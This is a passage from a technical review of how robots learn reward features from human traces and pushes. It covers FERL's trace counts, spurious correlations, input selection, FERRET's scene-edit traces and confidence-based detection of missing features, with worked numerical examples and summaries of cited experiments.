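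Traces meet neither condition. A trace gives each pair of states once, in one order. Neighbouring states in an evenly spaced trace differ by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model predicts that the person would put them in the wrong order 49 per cent of the time. If people followed the model, their traces would not look like smooth movements. The formula works as a convenient loss here, but it doesn't realistically describe how someone moves an arm, and the gaps it produces between feature values don't measure how strongly the person feels about them.

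### Why the shape matters in a linear reward

The shape of the feature's curve matters because a linear reward adds up the feature's values over the trajectory and weighs them against other features. Any steadily falling curve would do if the robot only had to tell which of two states was closer to the laptop.

Suppose a robot that minimises the total laptop feature has to choose between two paths of two states each. The first path stays 15 centimetres from the laptop. The second passes 6 centimetres from it, then moves far enough away that the feature is 0. With the plain feature, the totals are 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.8 + 0 = 0.8, so the robot takes the second path. If the feature is squared, the totals are 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and 0.64 + 0 = 0.64, so it takes the first.

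The same thing happens when the robot weighs the laptop against the height of the cup. Suppose both features have a weight of −1, and the robot can hold the cup 15 centimetres from the laptop at a height value of 0.2, or 24 centimetres away at a height value of 0.45. The total penalties are 0.7 and 0.65 with the plain laptop feature, so the robot moves the cup away, but 0.45 and 0.49 with the squared feature, so it keeps the cup at 15 centimetres.

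A later correction can change the learned feature's weight, but that scales the curve without changing its shape. Changing the squared feature's weight to −1.2 just about reverses the second choice. But moving from 6 centimetres to the laptop's centre then adds a penalty of 0.43 instead of the correct 0.2, so the robot will accept too much height to avoid that penalty.

A similar problem arises when language models are trained on more than one reward. Any steadily increasing transformation of a learned reward leaves its ranking of answers unchanged. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) ask which transformation to use when adding rewards for two properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In one example, the first answer has a 90 per cent chance of beating a reference answer on each property, while the second has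 a 99 per cent chance on one and a 45 per cent chance on the other. The raw Bradley-Terry rewards add up to the same total for both answers. Wang and colleagues propose a transformation that makes the sum reflect the chance that an answer is good on both properties, and training then favours the first answer by a factor of about 1.8. They choose the shape of the transformation according to what the sum should mean, whereas FERL's rescaling sets only the two ends of the curve.

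One way to determine more of the curve is to use the percentages. A teacher who thinks that 15 centimetres is half as bad as being right above the laptop could start a few traces there at 50 per cent, which would set the feature's value to 0.5 at that distance. Another way is to combine the features with a more flexible function than a weighted sum, so that later corrections or demonstrations can change the curve's shape. Bobu and colleagues note that their method does not require a linear reward, but they use one to keep the number of reward parameters small. Fitting a more flexible reward would require more input from the person.

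## How many traces does a feature need?

Traces take a person's time, so the method is practical only if it needs just a few. Bobu and colleagues measured how a learned feature's error changes with the number of traces, using their six features and the seven-joint JACO arm. Four traces were enough for the simplest features, but ten were too few for the hardest.

### How they measured the error

To test a given number of traces, the experimenters drew that many at random from the 20 or 40 they had collected for the feature and trained a network on them. They did this ten times for each number.

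They then compared each network with the ground truth on 10,000 states, sampled uniformly from everywhere the arm can reach. Many of these states are far from any trace, so a network that only memorised its training data would do badly. The measure is the mean squared error, divided by the average error of untrained networks with random parameters:

$$\text{normalised error} = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{random}}}, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \sum_{s} \left(\hat\phi(s) - \phi_{\text{true}}(s)\right)^2$$

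A perfect feature has a normalised error of 0, and an untrained network has one of about 1.

An untrained network is an easy baseline to beat, especially for a feature like the laptop, which is 0 in most places. Suppose a ninth of the test states are within 0.3 metres of the laptop horizontally. A learned feature that is 0 everywhere would be useless, because it would let the robot carry coffee over the keyboard, but its mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 1 would be only 0.019. A network that gives every state 0.5 would have an error of 0.23. If untrained networks do about that badly, the useless feature gets a normalised error of 0.08. A constant could not do nearly so well for the table feature, which varies over the whole workspace. A low normalised error is therefore weaker evidence of learning for some features than for others, and it helps to look at maps of the learned values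 too.

### Results for the six features

Bobu and colleagues plot the errors as curves and describe the main results in words. They also show maps of the features learned from ten traces.

| Feature | Traces in the pool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 20 | Performs well with 4 traces |
| Laptop | 20 | Performs well with 4 traces |
| Cup upright | 20 | Close to the ground truth with 10 |
| Laptop in a new place | 40 | Close to the ground truth with 10 |
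| Distance from a person | 20 | Close to the ground truth with 10 |
| Between two objects | 40 | General shape with 10, but not the fine structure |

The entries for the cup, the moved laptop and the person are based on a general statement that most of the learned features resemble the ground truth very well, with "between objects" as the only named exception. The laptop map peaks above the laptop, so that network learned more than a feature that is 0 everywhere.

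The table feature is easy to learn because it depends only on the height of the hand. If the teacher lowers the hand in four different places, the ordered pairs show that height matters, and the ties between starts and between ends show that horizontal position doesn't.

The "between objects" feature has two peaks with a lower ridge between them. With ten traces, the network learned roughly where the objects were but did not reproduce the finer differences around them. A network that received only the positions of the hand and the two objects did capture those differences, so the number of traces was not the only cause.

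The figure of four traces also depends on the pools, because each draw was a random sample of traces that experts had planned to cover the space. Four traces chosen to complement each other might do better than the average draw, and four similar ones would probably do worse.

### What the statistical tests establish

Bobu and colleagues ran three analyses of variance, tests that compare the differences between groups with the scatter inside them.

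In one test, trained networks differed clearly from untrained ones at the largest number of traces (F(1, 113) = 372, p < 0.0001). This shows that the networks learned something from the traces, but not that the features are good enough for a robot to use.

Another analysis found that the error depends on the number of traces (F(8, 526) = 21.1, p < 0.0001). The degrees of freedom are consistent with 540 trained networks, from ten draws for each combination of six features and nine numbers of traces. These figures imply that the number of traces accounts for about 24 per cent of the variation in error that remains after removing the average differences between features. The rest comes from differences in how features respond to extra traces, which traces were drawn, and the random starting parameters.

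This test treats the nine trace counts as unordered labels, so it shows that the average error differs between them, but not that it falls as traces are added. The evidence for a fall comes from the curves, and Bobu and colleagues say only that these show the error decreasing for most features.

The last test showed that the standard error across the ten draws also changed with the number of traces (F(8, 45) = 3.10, p = 0.007), and the curves show that it fell as traces were added. Bobu and colleagues conclude that more data makes the method less sensitive to which traces it receives.

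That is plausible, but part of the effect comes from the design. Two random draws of ten traces from a pool of 20 share five traces on average, whereas two draws of two traces rarely share any, so the larger training sets are more alike. If the error behaved like a simple average over the traces, this overlap alone would make its spread at ten traces about 27 per cent smaller than if each draw used new traces. The spread also tends to shrink when the average error does, because errors cannot go below zero.

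The overlap also affects the p-values, because an analysis of variance assumes independent observations. Strictly, the tests apply only to resampling from these particular pools, so they cannot show how much the results would vary between teachers.

### Do later experiments agree?

These results date from 2020. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* and the 2022 article describe the same experiment with the same test statistics, so they count as one piece of evidence.

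Ngui and colleagues repeated part of the original experiment in 2024 on a different arm, a UR5e, using code that Bobu and colleagues had released. They collected 20 traces each for the table, laptop and person features and trained on ten random subsets of ten traces. The learned features broadly resembled the ground truth, which supports the claim that ten traces are enough for these three features. But they never varied the number of traces, so their experiment does not test whether four would be enough. They also reported mean squared errors without dividing by the error of an untrained network, so their values cannot be compared directly with the original curves.

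In October 2026, Ngui and colleagues varied the number of traces, with five training runs for each number, on a feature for avoiding a laptop. FERL learned the feature from traces of the robot's movement, as did three newer models, one of which needed more traces than the rest. This agrees with the original result for the laptop. They also measured the learned feature's rank correlation with the ground truth and how well its values picked out the states where the true feature is 0.4 or higher. A feature equal to 0 everywhere could not do well on either measure.

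So the later work supports the results for the easier features. Neither experiment retested the features for the cup, the moved laptop or "between objects", and the researchers themselves gave the traces in both.

The 2026 experiment also included a scene with a cup next to the laptop, where none of the models learned from robot traces that the feature belonged to the laptop. More traces of the same kind can still leave it unclear which object the feature belongs to.

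### Why coverage matters more than the count

Ten traces of 31 states give 4,650 ordered pairs, but most of those pairs follow from others. If each state in a trace ranks above the next one, all 465 orderings in the trace follow from the 30 comparisons between neighbours. The ties are also redundant, since nine are enough to make the ten starts equal and nine more do the same for the ends. Ten traces therefore contain at most 318 separate facts about order.

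Giving the robot the same trace ten times adds no new information. The ordering loss becomes ten times as large, but the same feature values minimise it. The new ties connect identical states, which have equal values whatever the network does. Training runs for more steps and may fit that one trace more closely, but the robot learns nothing about the rest of the workspace.

Traces that are merely similar have nearly the same problem. Suppose a teacher gives ten traces for the laptop and pulls the arm to the left every time. The hand's left-right position, scaled to be 1 above the laptop's centre and 0 at 30 centimetres to the left, fits these traces perfectly, because it puts every pair in the right order and gives all the starts one value and all the ends another. But this feature keeps rising to the right of the centre and reaches 2 at 30 centimetres, so the robot would treat that harmless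 spot as twice as bad as the space above the keyboard. This kind of mistake is fairly likely because networks built from leaky ReLUs tend to continue in straight lines beyond their training data. One trace to the right would rule the feature out, because it would put all 465 of that trace's pairs in the wrong order.

The teacher may not have to cover every side. If the laptop pool had five traces on each of four sides, a random draw of four would miss at least one side 87 per cent of the time. Four traces still did well on average, so the network can apparently fill in some gaps between traces. Filling them in is easier for a single round peak than for two peaks and a ridge.

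The traces also need to cover a range of heights. If they all stay 20 centimetres above the table, they provide no evidence about whether a cup 60 centimetres above the laptop is a problem.

The clearest case is an object that moves. While the laptop stays in one place, its coordinates are the same in every training state, so no number of traces around it can show what should happen when those coordinates change. The teacher has to move the laptop, and then the traces need to vary in direction, height and laptop position at once. Covering every combination of four directions, three heights and five positions would take 60 traces, more than the 40 in the pool, so the teacher has to rely on the network to apply what it learned at one position to the others.

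### Letting the robot choose where a trace starts

People can't easily see which parts of the workspace their traces have missed. This is another reason for the robot to ask for traces where several networks disagree, as Bobu and colleagues propose. They take the idea from *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, a 2020 paper by Siddharth Reddy and others.

The networks would train on the same traces but could start from different random parameters. They should give similar values near the traces, where the data constrain them all in the same way, but may differ elsewhere. With ten leftward traces, they might all give about 0.5 at 15 centimetres to the left of the laptop, but anything from 0.4 to 1.5 at the same distance to the right. The robot would then ask for a trace from the right side, train the networks again and look for the next place where their values differ.

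Bobu and colleagues don't discuss a difficulty with having the robot choose where a trace starts. By default, a trace has to start where the feature is highest, but the networks can disagree anywhere. At 15 centimetres to the right of the laptop, the true value is 0.5, so the person would have to give a starting percentage of 50. If the robot picked a state where the feature was already at its lowest, no falling trace could start there. It might work better for the robot to name a state that the trace should pass through and let the person decide where to start.

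Agreement between the networks can also be misleading. Because they share a design and a set of traces, they might all continue the same straight line to the right of the laptop and agree on wrong values, leaving the robot with no reason to ask.

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of this idea with feature traces, but there is evidence from other kinds of input. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), Mehta and Losey trained three reward models and had the robot use their disagreement to choose pairs of trajectories for a person to compare. The robot learned the reward faster when it chose its questions this way. In 2021, Bobu and colleagues taught a robot with labels of 0 and 1. That robot also chose some of its own questions, but it used a single network's uncertainty instead of disagreement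 between several. In both cases the person only had to answer a question, which is simpler than producing a whole movement from an unfamiliar starting point.

The existing pools would make a first test easy. The robot could start with two traces and use the networks' disagreement to choose which of the remaining 18 to add next. Comparing the resulting error curve with the one for random draws would show how many traces the method saves, at least when an expert has already planned good ones.

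## Why can a network learn the wrong feature from correct traces?

Pulling the arm away from a laptop also bends the elbow, turns the wrist, and moves the hand away from the edge of the table and from a cup next to the laptop. Ngui and colleagues use a movement like this to show that one trace can have many explanations. With several objects on the table, the trace doesn't show which object mattered, or whether it mattered because of its type or its condition, such as a cup being full.

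The teacher's trace is correct because the laptop feature falls along all of it, but other quantities fall with it, and a network can reach a low loss by using any of them. A quantity that rises steadily works just as well, since the network can reverse its sign. A pattern that holds in the training data but not elsewhere is called a spurious correlation.

Traces in several directions rule out some wrong features. If the hand moves towards the edge of the table in one trace and away from it in another, distance from the edge cannot be the feature. The positions of the arm's joints are harder to rule out, because the joints move with the hand. Suppose the wrist is in about the same place at the start of every trace and moves 25 centimetres while the hand moves 30. A feature that falls from 1 at that place to 0 at 25 centimetres away puts all 4,650 pairs from ten traces in the right order,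 and gives all the starts one value and all the ends another. But if the robot later reaches over the laptop from the opposite side, the hand can be right above the keyboard while the wrist is 25 centimetres from where it started in the traces. The wrong feature is 0 there, so the reward contains no penalty for holding coffee over the laptop.

To prevent this, the teacher would have to start traces with the arm in different postures, which is easy to forget when teaching a feature about a laptop.

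### Why extra inputs can hurt

Seven joint angles and the positions of two objects, 13 numbers in all, are enough to calculate the position and orientation of every part of the JACO arm. A network could in principle learn this geometry by itself, but Bobu and colleagues found that it learned better features from less data when they calculated the position and rotation of each joint beforehand and included them in the input. The input then had 97 numbers, 84 of which could be calculated from the other 13.

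| Input | Full description | Reduced description | Positions only | Orientation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | 7 | – | – | – |
| Joint positions | 21 | 21 | 21 | – |
| Object positions | 6 | 6 | 6 | – |
| Rotation matrices | 63 (all joints) | 9 (hand only) | – | 9 (hand only) |
| Total | 97 | 36 | 27 | 9 |

With all 97 numbers as input, the network often picked up spurious correlations, and the learned features generalised worse. More, and more varied, traces could have fixed this, but Bobu and colleagues wanted to limit the teacher's work, so they cut the input to 36 numbers. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* reports that it was still "surprisingly difficult" to train on positions and orientations together, so in the main experiments each network received either the 27 position numbers or the 9 orientation numbers.

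This qualifies the finding that four to ten traces are enough for most features. The networks in that experiment benefited from the experimenters' knowledge of what each feature depended on. When Bobu and colleagues repeated the experiment with all 36 numbers, the error was higher for every feature and every number of traces. The spurious correlations did little harm to the table, cup, laptop and "between objects" features, but they made the person feature and the laptop in a new place significantly worse. These two may be more vulnerable because their traces have to contain more information. The person feature falls at different rates in different directions, and the moved laptop requires the network to compare two positions that both vary.

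Even the 27 position coordinates can be too many. The network that captured the finer structure of "between objects" received only nine, for the hand and the two objects. The other 18 describe the rest of the arm. Bobu and colleagues compared the two networks by looking at maps of the learned values and give no error figures, so the size of the gain is unknown. A robot also couldn't safely discard those 18 by default, because they include the elbow's position, which it would need if the owner wanted the elbow kept away from a vase.

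### Letting the robot pick its inputs

Bobu and colleagues also tried a simple rule for choosing between positions and orientation automatically. The robot splits the traces in half and trains one network per input group on one half, for 10 epochs instead of the usual 100. It then computes each network's loss on the other half and keeps the group with the lower loss. Finally, it trains that group's network on all the traces.

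The rule chose the right group in about 85 per cent of experiments, against 50 per cent for a coin toss. On average, it repaired the damage to the person feature and the moved laptop. It also made the results more variable, because a network given the wrong group does worse than one given all 36 numbers. For example, a laptop feature trained only on the hand's orientation cannot depend on where the hand is, however good the traces are. Errors become more likely as the robot learns more features. If the choices are independent, a robot that learns three features gets all three groups right about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³).

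The rule also fails when a feature depends on both groups, such as keeping the cup upright only when it is near the laptop.

A more serious problem is that the held-out traces come from the same teacher on the same occasion. If the teacher turns the hand the same way in every trace, the hand's orientation predicts the order of the held-out states just as well as its position does. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show how misleading held-out data can be in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained reward networks on more than 52,000 comparisons between simulated trajectories, then trained robots to maximise the learned rewards.

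| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, almost all the training movements approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance between them. As a result, the robot got a higher reward for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Ten traces for a laptop feature that all move left can cause the same kind of error.

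In the reaching task, performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and velocities, but accuracy on held-out data improved only slightly. Across their experiments, validation error did not correlate strongly with the robot's performance. They studied whole rewards learned from comparisons, so their numbers don't apply to traces. But FERL's rule also relies on held-out data and can fail for the same reason.

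### Asking about the inputs

Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask the person which group of inputs is relevant. They also suggest Invariant Risk Minimization, a method from causal learning that looks for relationships that hold across several training environments. They tested neither idea with traces.

A newer method, *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), gets similar information from what the person says. It combines demonstrations with spoken-style instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model marks which of the 19 numbers in the robot's state matter for the instruction. For the laptop instruction, it should mark the six that give the positions of the hand and the laptop.

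They compared two ways of using the marks. One sets every unmarked number to zero, which resembles FERL's choice of a single input group. The other keeps all the numbers but adds a penalty to the loss:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \sum_{s} \sum_{j} (1 - m_j)\, \left| r(s^{(j)}) - r(s) \right|$$

Here m_j is 1 if number j is marked as relevant and 0 if not, r is the learned reward, and s^(j) is the state s with random noise added to number j. Training penalizes the network whenever changing an irrelevant number changes the reward.

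With perfect marks, both versions did better than a baseline that used the instructions but no marks. With the language model's marks, setting numbers to zero worked poorly, especially as demonstrations increased, but the penalty still worked well. On average, the baseline needed 4.7 times as much data to match the version with the penalty. Hwang and colleagues think zeroing did badly because it deletes useful information whenever a mark is wrong, whereas a network with the penalty can still use a number that was wrongly left unmarked if the demonstrations strongly support it.

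The same penalty would be easy to add to FERL's loss. The robot could then keep all 36 numbers, and the penalty would discourage the network from using the less likely group, so a wrong guess would do less harm. Hwang and colleagues worked only with demonstrations, so it is still unknown whether the penalty helps with traces.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Better inputs cannot resolve every ambiguity. If a cup always stands next to the laptop, moving the hand away from one also moves it away from the other, and the network needs both positions as inputs in case either matters. For such cases, Ngui and colleagues proposed traces in which the robot repeats one fixed motion while the person moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. For example, the person might slide the laptop out from under the robot's path and leave the cup where it is. The arm's posture, speed and path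 stay the same, so none of them can explain the change.

Their method, FERRET (Feature Learning from Environmental and Robot-Relational Edit Traces), learns from both kinds of trace with the same basic loss as FERL. The person gives the traces in extended reality, as in the group's earlier system. They can also change an object's condition there, for example by swapping an empty cup for a full one.

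Editing the scene also introduces an ambiguity, because sliding the laptop away from the robot's path changes its place on the table and its distance from the cup. A network that receives the laptop's coordinates could learn that laptops belong on the left side of the table. How the network represents the scene therefore heavily affects what it can learn from these traces, and Ngui and colleagues tested two designs.

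Their relational model describes the scene as a list of relations between the hand and each object. Each relation contains:

- the hand's position relative to the object, its distance from the object's centre, and its distance from the edge of the object's footprint
- the object's type, such as laptop, cup or vase
- the object's attributes, such as open, fragile or hot
- the attributes of anything the robot is carrying

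A small network g gives each relation r_o a score, and the model combines the scores of all the objects:

$$\phi(s) = \text{softplus}\left(\tau \log \sum_{o} e^{g(r_o)/\tau}\right)$$

With τ set to 0.5, the expression inside the brackets is close to the highest single score. If the laptop scores 3 and the cup scores 0, the expression equals 3.001, so the cup hardly affects it. The model then rescales the result to between 0 and 1.

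The model receives only relative positions, so moving the laptop 10 centimetres to the left changes its input in the same way as moving the hand 10 centimetres to the right. It therefore cannot learn that laptops belong on the left. Its input also leaves out the wrist, so it cannot mistake the wrist's position for the feature. However, it also can't learn a feature that does depend on the elbow or the tilt of the hand, and an engineer has to choose the relations and specify each object's type and attributes manually.

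The graph model leaves more of this to the network. It represents the scene as connected nodes, with one for the hand, one for each object's centre and eight for its corners. Each connection carries the relative position of its two nodes and the distance between them. In each round of message passing, every node updates its numbers using those of its connected nodes. After the last round, the model reads the feature from the hand's node.

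Ngui and colleagues built two versions, Graph and SoftGraph. Graph uses two rounds, so the hand can also get information about how objects are positioned relative to each other, such as an open cup being next to a laptop. SoftGraph uses one round and can only consider pairs. It also compresses long distances so that no connection has a relative position larger than 1. The compression is meant to stop a large object such as the table from standing in for absolute position, but it weakens the signal.

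### What FERRET's tests found

Ngui and colleagues compared the three models with FERL in three scenarios. They plot the errors as curves and give no numbers in the text, so the table describes how the models performed relative to the true feature and to each other.

| Scenario | Type of trace | FERL | Relational | Graph | SoftGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a laptop | Moving the robot | Learns the feature | Learns the feature | Learns it, but needs more traces | Learns the feature |
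| Avoid a laptop | Moving the laptop | High values only in small areas above the laptop | Learns the feature | Area much too wide | Area much too wide |
| Avoid a laptop with a harmless cup beside it | Moving the robot | Cannot separate laptop and cup | Cannot separate them | Cannot separate them | Cannot separate them |
| Avoid a laptop with a harmless cup beside it | Moving the laptop | Doesn't link the feature to the laptop | Close to the true feature | Area too wide | Area too wide |
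| Avoid a laptop only when carrying an open cup | Moving the robot | Same feature for open and closed cups | Less accurate for the closed cup than the graph models | Almost no error for the closed cup | Almost no error for the closed cup |

The scenario with the harmless cup gives the best evidence for moving objects in the traces. The laptop was in a different place during testing, and all four models trained on robot traces still gave high values near where the laptop and cup had originally stood. When trained on traces that moved the laptop, the relational model learned roughly the right feature. Its design was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the traces.

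FERL did poorly with these traces. One possible reason is that the robot's motion never changes in them, which lets a network order the scenes by the laptop's place on the table alone. Ngui and colleagues attribute the failure to too little information about the scene in FERL's input, but that input includes the objects' positions, from which a network could in principle work out the distance between the hand and the laptop.

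With traces that moved the laptop, both versions of the graph model learned to avoid a much larger area than necessary. This matters in a small workspace because doubling the radius of an area makes it four times as large. They did best in the open-cup scenario, but it used only robot traces, so that result doesn't show whether they can learn from moved objects. No model was best in all three scenarios, and the only one that learned well from moved objects relied on relations the researchers had designed by hand.

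The tests were also small, with five training runs for each number of traces, and the researchers gave all the traces themselves. All three scenarios concern keeping the robot's hand away from a laptop. None tests a rule about how objects should be placed relative to each other, although such rules are one of the main reasons to move objects. Ngui and colleagues plan a user study of how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene.

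### From known positions to camera data

FERL and FERRET both require the robot to know where the objects are. A robot in a home usually has to work this out from a camera, and existing software for doing so is unreliable when objects are unfamiliar or partly hidden. Learning a feature directly from camera data avoids this step but makes spurious correlations more likely, because the input is much larger. Bobu and colleagues showed that FERL works with an input of 27 numbers and left images to future work.

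A related method, Perceptual Concept Bootstrapping, handles camera data in two stages. Bobu and colleagues used it to teach relations such as "near" with yes-or-no labels rather than traces. Their work shows how a simple feature can be turned into one that works on camera data, but not how well traces would do this.

The first stage takes place in a simulator, where the robot has each object's exact position, orientation and size. The person labels simulated scenes, for example by answering whether two objects are near each other, and a small network learns the concept from this simple description. In the second stage, the small network labels 80,000 random scenes without help from the person. For each scene, the simulator also produces a point cloud, which is the set of surface points a depth camera would record. A larger network then learns to predict the labels from the point clouds alone.

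Bobu and colleagues tested nine concepts, each relating a moving object to a fixed one or to the vertical. They compared their method with a network trained directly on point clouds labeled by the person.

| Concept | What it measures | Direct training on point clouds |
|---|---|---|
| Above | Angle between the line joining the objects and the vertical | Reaches about 70% |
| Above, by overlap | Overlap of the two objects as seen from above | Reaches about 70% |
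| Near | Closeness of the two objects | Reaches about 70% |
| Upright | Tilt of the moving object | No better than chance |
| Aligned horizontally | Angle between the objects' horizontal axes | No better than chance |
| Aligned vertically | Angle between the objects' vertical axes | No better than chance |
| Forward | Direction of the moving object from the fixed object's front | No better than chance |
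| Front | The same, but only within 45 degrees | No better than chance |
| Top | Direction of the moving object from the fixed object's top | No better than chance |

Half the test scenes had the answer yes and half had the answer no, so guessing would get about 50 per cent right. For most concepts, the two-stage method classified at least 80 per cent of the test scenes correctly after a person had labelled 500 scenes chosen by the robot. It needed only 200 scenes when the person arranged them instead. But an expert took 2 minutes to label 100 scenes and 10 minutes to arrange 100, so labelling 500 would take about 10 minutes and arranging 200 about 20.

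Classifying scenes is easier than using a concept to decide where to put something. When Bobu and colleagues used concepts learned with the two-stage method to choose new positions for the moving object, more than 50 per cent of the positions satisfied the true concept, compared with just over 10 per cent for some concepts trained directly on point clouds. A success rate not far above 50 per cent would still mean many misplaced objects. The team also ran the learned concepts on a real arm with a depth camera and reports good placements for objects that the network had never seen, but gives no success rate.

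The same experiments support asking people about the inputs. Before training the small network, the robot could ask whether the concept concerns only one object, whether it depends on the objects' relative or absolute positions, and whether their sizes matter. The answers let it drop irrelevant or redundant inputs, which sped up learning considerably for all nine concepts. Answering three questions takes little effort compared with giving hundreds of labels, and the questions would work equally well before a person gives a set of traces.

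However, a program with access to the true concepts gave all the answers in these comparisons. Bobu and colleagues did test random labelling errors. The small network tolerated error rates of about 1 to 10 per cent, but its accuracy dropped sharply at 25 per cent. They point out that real people may not make mistakes at random. Someone who consistently judges tall objects to be nearer than they are would teach the small network a wrong concept, and the 80,000 automatic labels would then pass the same error on to the camera network.

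## How does the robot notice that a feature is missing?

In FERL, the robot asks for traces only when its features explain a push poorly. It measures how well they explain each push by estimating β, its confidence, with a method from a 2020 paper by Bobu and colleagues, who assume that people don't push harder than they need to. If a much gentler push would have changed the known features just as much, the person was probably using the extra effort to change a feature the robot doesn't know about.

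### Comparing a push with the cheapest alternative

The robot first works out the path that the push implies and the feature totals along it. It then searches for the smallest push that would have led to the same totals. The confidence depends on the difference between the squared sizes of the two pushes:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

Here u is the actual push, measured as torques on the joints, and u* is the push that takes the least effort. k is the number of directions in which a push can act (seven for an arm with seven joints), and λ sets how much the person minds effort.

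The formula follows from the noisily rational model. Pushes that lead to the same feature totals score equally well on the features, so a person choosing among them should care only about effort. If D is the difference in squared size, the part of the push's log-probability that depends on β is (k/2) log β − βλD. A high β makes wasted effort very improbable, while a low β spreads the probability over many pushes. The log-probability is highest at β = k/(2λD).

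Suppose the laptop's owner can push the arm in only two directions, sideways and down, and λ is 1, so that k/(2λ) is also 1. The robot has a height feature but no laptop feature, so only the downward part of a push affects a feature it has. If the owner pushes with 4 units of force sideways and 3 down, written (4, 3), the squared size is 16 + 9 = 25. The smallest push with the same effect on height is (0, 3), with a squared size of 9. The confidence is 1/(25 − 9) = 1/16, or about 0.06. This is below FERL's threshold of 0.1, so the robot asks for traces. If the owner pushes (0.5, 3) instead, the squared sizes are 9.25 and 9, so the confidence is 4 and the robot only updates its weights.

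In this example, the difference is the square of the sideways part of the push, so the confidence depends on how hard the person pushes as well as on the direction. A push of (3, 0) has nothing to do with height, but its confidence is 1/9, or 0.11, so the robot doesn't ask for traces. A push of (4, 30) is less than 8 degrees off vertical, so the person is almost certainly trying to lower the cup, but the confidence is 1/16 again and the robot asks for traces. A measure based on the angle between the actual push and the push that takes the least effort would handle both cases better.

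### Where the threshold comes from

In FERL, the arm records its deviation from the planned path 100 times a second during a push, and the robot estimates its confidence from the first of these measurements. Bobu and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.1 without extensive tuning, and they don't report how often it led to the right decision.

Doubling λ halves every confidence value, and measuring the torques in different units also changes the values, so a threshold of 0.1 that works on one arm may not work on another.

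The 2020 paper dealt with this by calibrating the confidence. Bobu and colleagues collected pushes for which they knew whether the robot had the relevant feature, and fitted a chi-squared distribution to the confidences in each group. The robot could then turn a new confidence into a probability that its features explained the push. The choice of λ then doesn't matter, as long as it stays the same throughout. But the team had no way to automate collecting the calibration data.

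### The version for demonstrations

In a demonstration, the person controls the whole path, so the robot has no planned path from which to measure a push. It uses Bayes' rule instead. It keeps a probability b for every combination of weights θ and confidence β, and multiplies it by the probability that the noisily rational model gives to the demonstration τ:

$$b'(\theta, \beta) \propto P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta)\, b(\theta, \beta)$$

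Bobu and colleagues used 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and treated all 171 combinations as equally probable at the start. A demonstration that scores 1 point below the best trajectory is e¹⁰⁰ times less probable than it at β = 100, but only 1 per cent less probable at β = 0.01. A high β is therefore most probable only if the demonstration is close to the best trajectory for some set of weights. If the most probable β is low for all 19 sets, the robot can conclude that its features don't explain what the person did.

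The earlier example of people keeping the cup away from their bodies comes from a test with four tasks. In each task, twelve people guided the arm from a shelf to a table, past a laptop, and the robot had only its efficiency, table and laptop features.

| What people had to do | Did the robot have the feature? | Result from single demonstrations | Result from all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Correct weights with high confidence in 10 of 12 cases | Correct weights, but lower confidence |
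| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low confidence in all weights | Even lower confidence |
| The same, from another starting position | No | High confidence in the laptop feature for some, low confidence for others | Low confidence, with the laptop feature slightly ahead |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer | Correct weights with fairly high confidence |

More demonstrations don't always raise the confidence, β. In the laptop task, the most probable β was about 100 for one good demonstration but only about 1 for all twelve together, because two people came too close to the laptop. The robot's estimate of the weights became more certain, but the robot also had evidence that people didn't follow those weights perfectly.

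The table task shows how a known feature can look like a missing one. The feature adds up the distance to the table over the whole path, so the best trajectory lowers the cup to the table at once and keeps it there. Most people lowered it gradually, which looked like a poor attempt.

### Does the confidence test work for pushes?

The 2020 paper also includes the two studies of pushes from the team's 2018 paper. In the first, people pushed the arm to change the cup's height, its orientation or its distance from them, while the robot followed a fixed path without learning. Afterwards, Bobu and colleagues recalculated the confidence for each push using different sets of known features, so the same push could count as explained or unexplained. Confidence was significantly higher when the set included the relevant feature (F(1, 521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017).

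These figures imply that whether the robot has the feature accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in confidence. This probably understates how useful the measure is, because a few very high values can dominate the variation. Confidence was close to zero for unexplained pushes but ranged widely for explained ones. Some explained pushes presumably had low confidence too, and with a fixed threshold the robot would request traces for these needlessly.

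The second study compared a robot that learned fully from every push with one that learned less from pushes its features probably didn't explain. The cup was either too high above the table or at the wrong angle. Each fault appeared in two tasks, one where the robot had the relevant feature and one where it didn't. The main measure was regret, the difference in feature totals between the ideal path and the one the robot took.

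On tasks with a missing feature, the cautious version had lower regret (p = 0.001) and its weights wandered less (p = 0.0025). Participants also noticed less unintended learning with it, but they didn't rate it as better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. That makes sense, because it avoided learning the wrong thing but still couldn't learn the right one without the missing feature.

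### False alarms and missed features

Low confidence can mean that a feature is missing or that the person pushed clumsily. Someone who wants the cup lower but leans on the arm might also push (4, 3), and the robot would then ask them to teach a feature it already has. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave. FERL judges a push by its first hundredth of a second, which might add to the problem if people need a moment to find the right direction.

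People often change several features by accident, so in the 2020 experiments the robot estimated a separate confidence for each feature. Separate confidences can also cause false alarms. Suppose the robot has one feature for each of the two directions, and the person pushes (4, 4) to change both. Each feature alone leaves a difference of 16, so both confidences are 1/16 even though no feature is missing.

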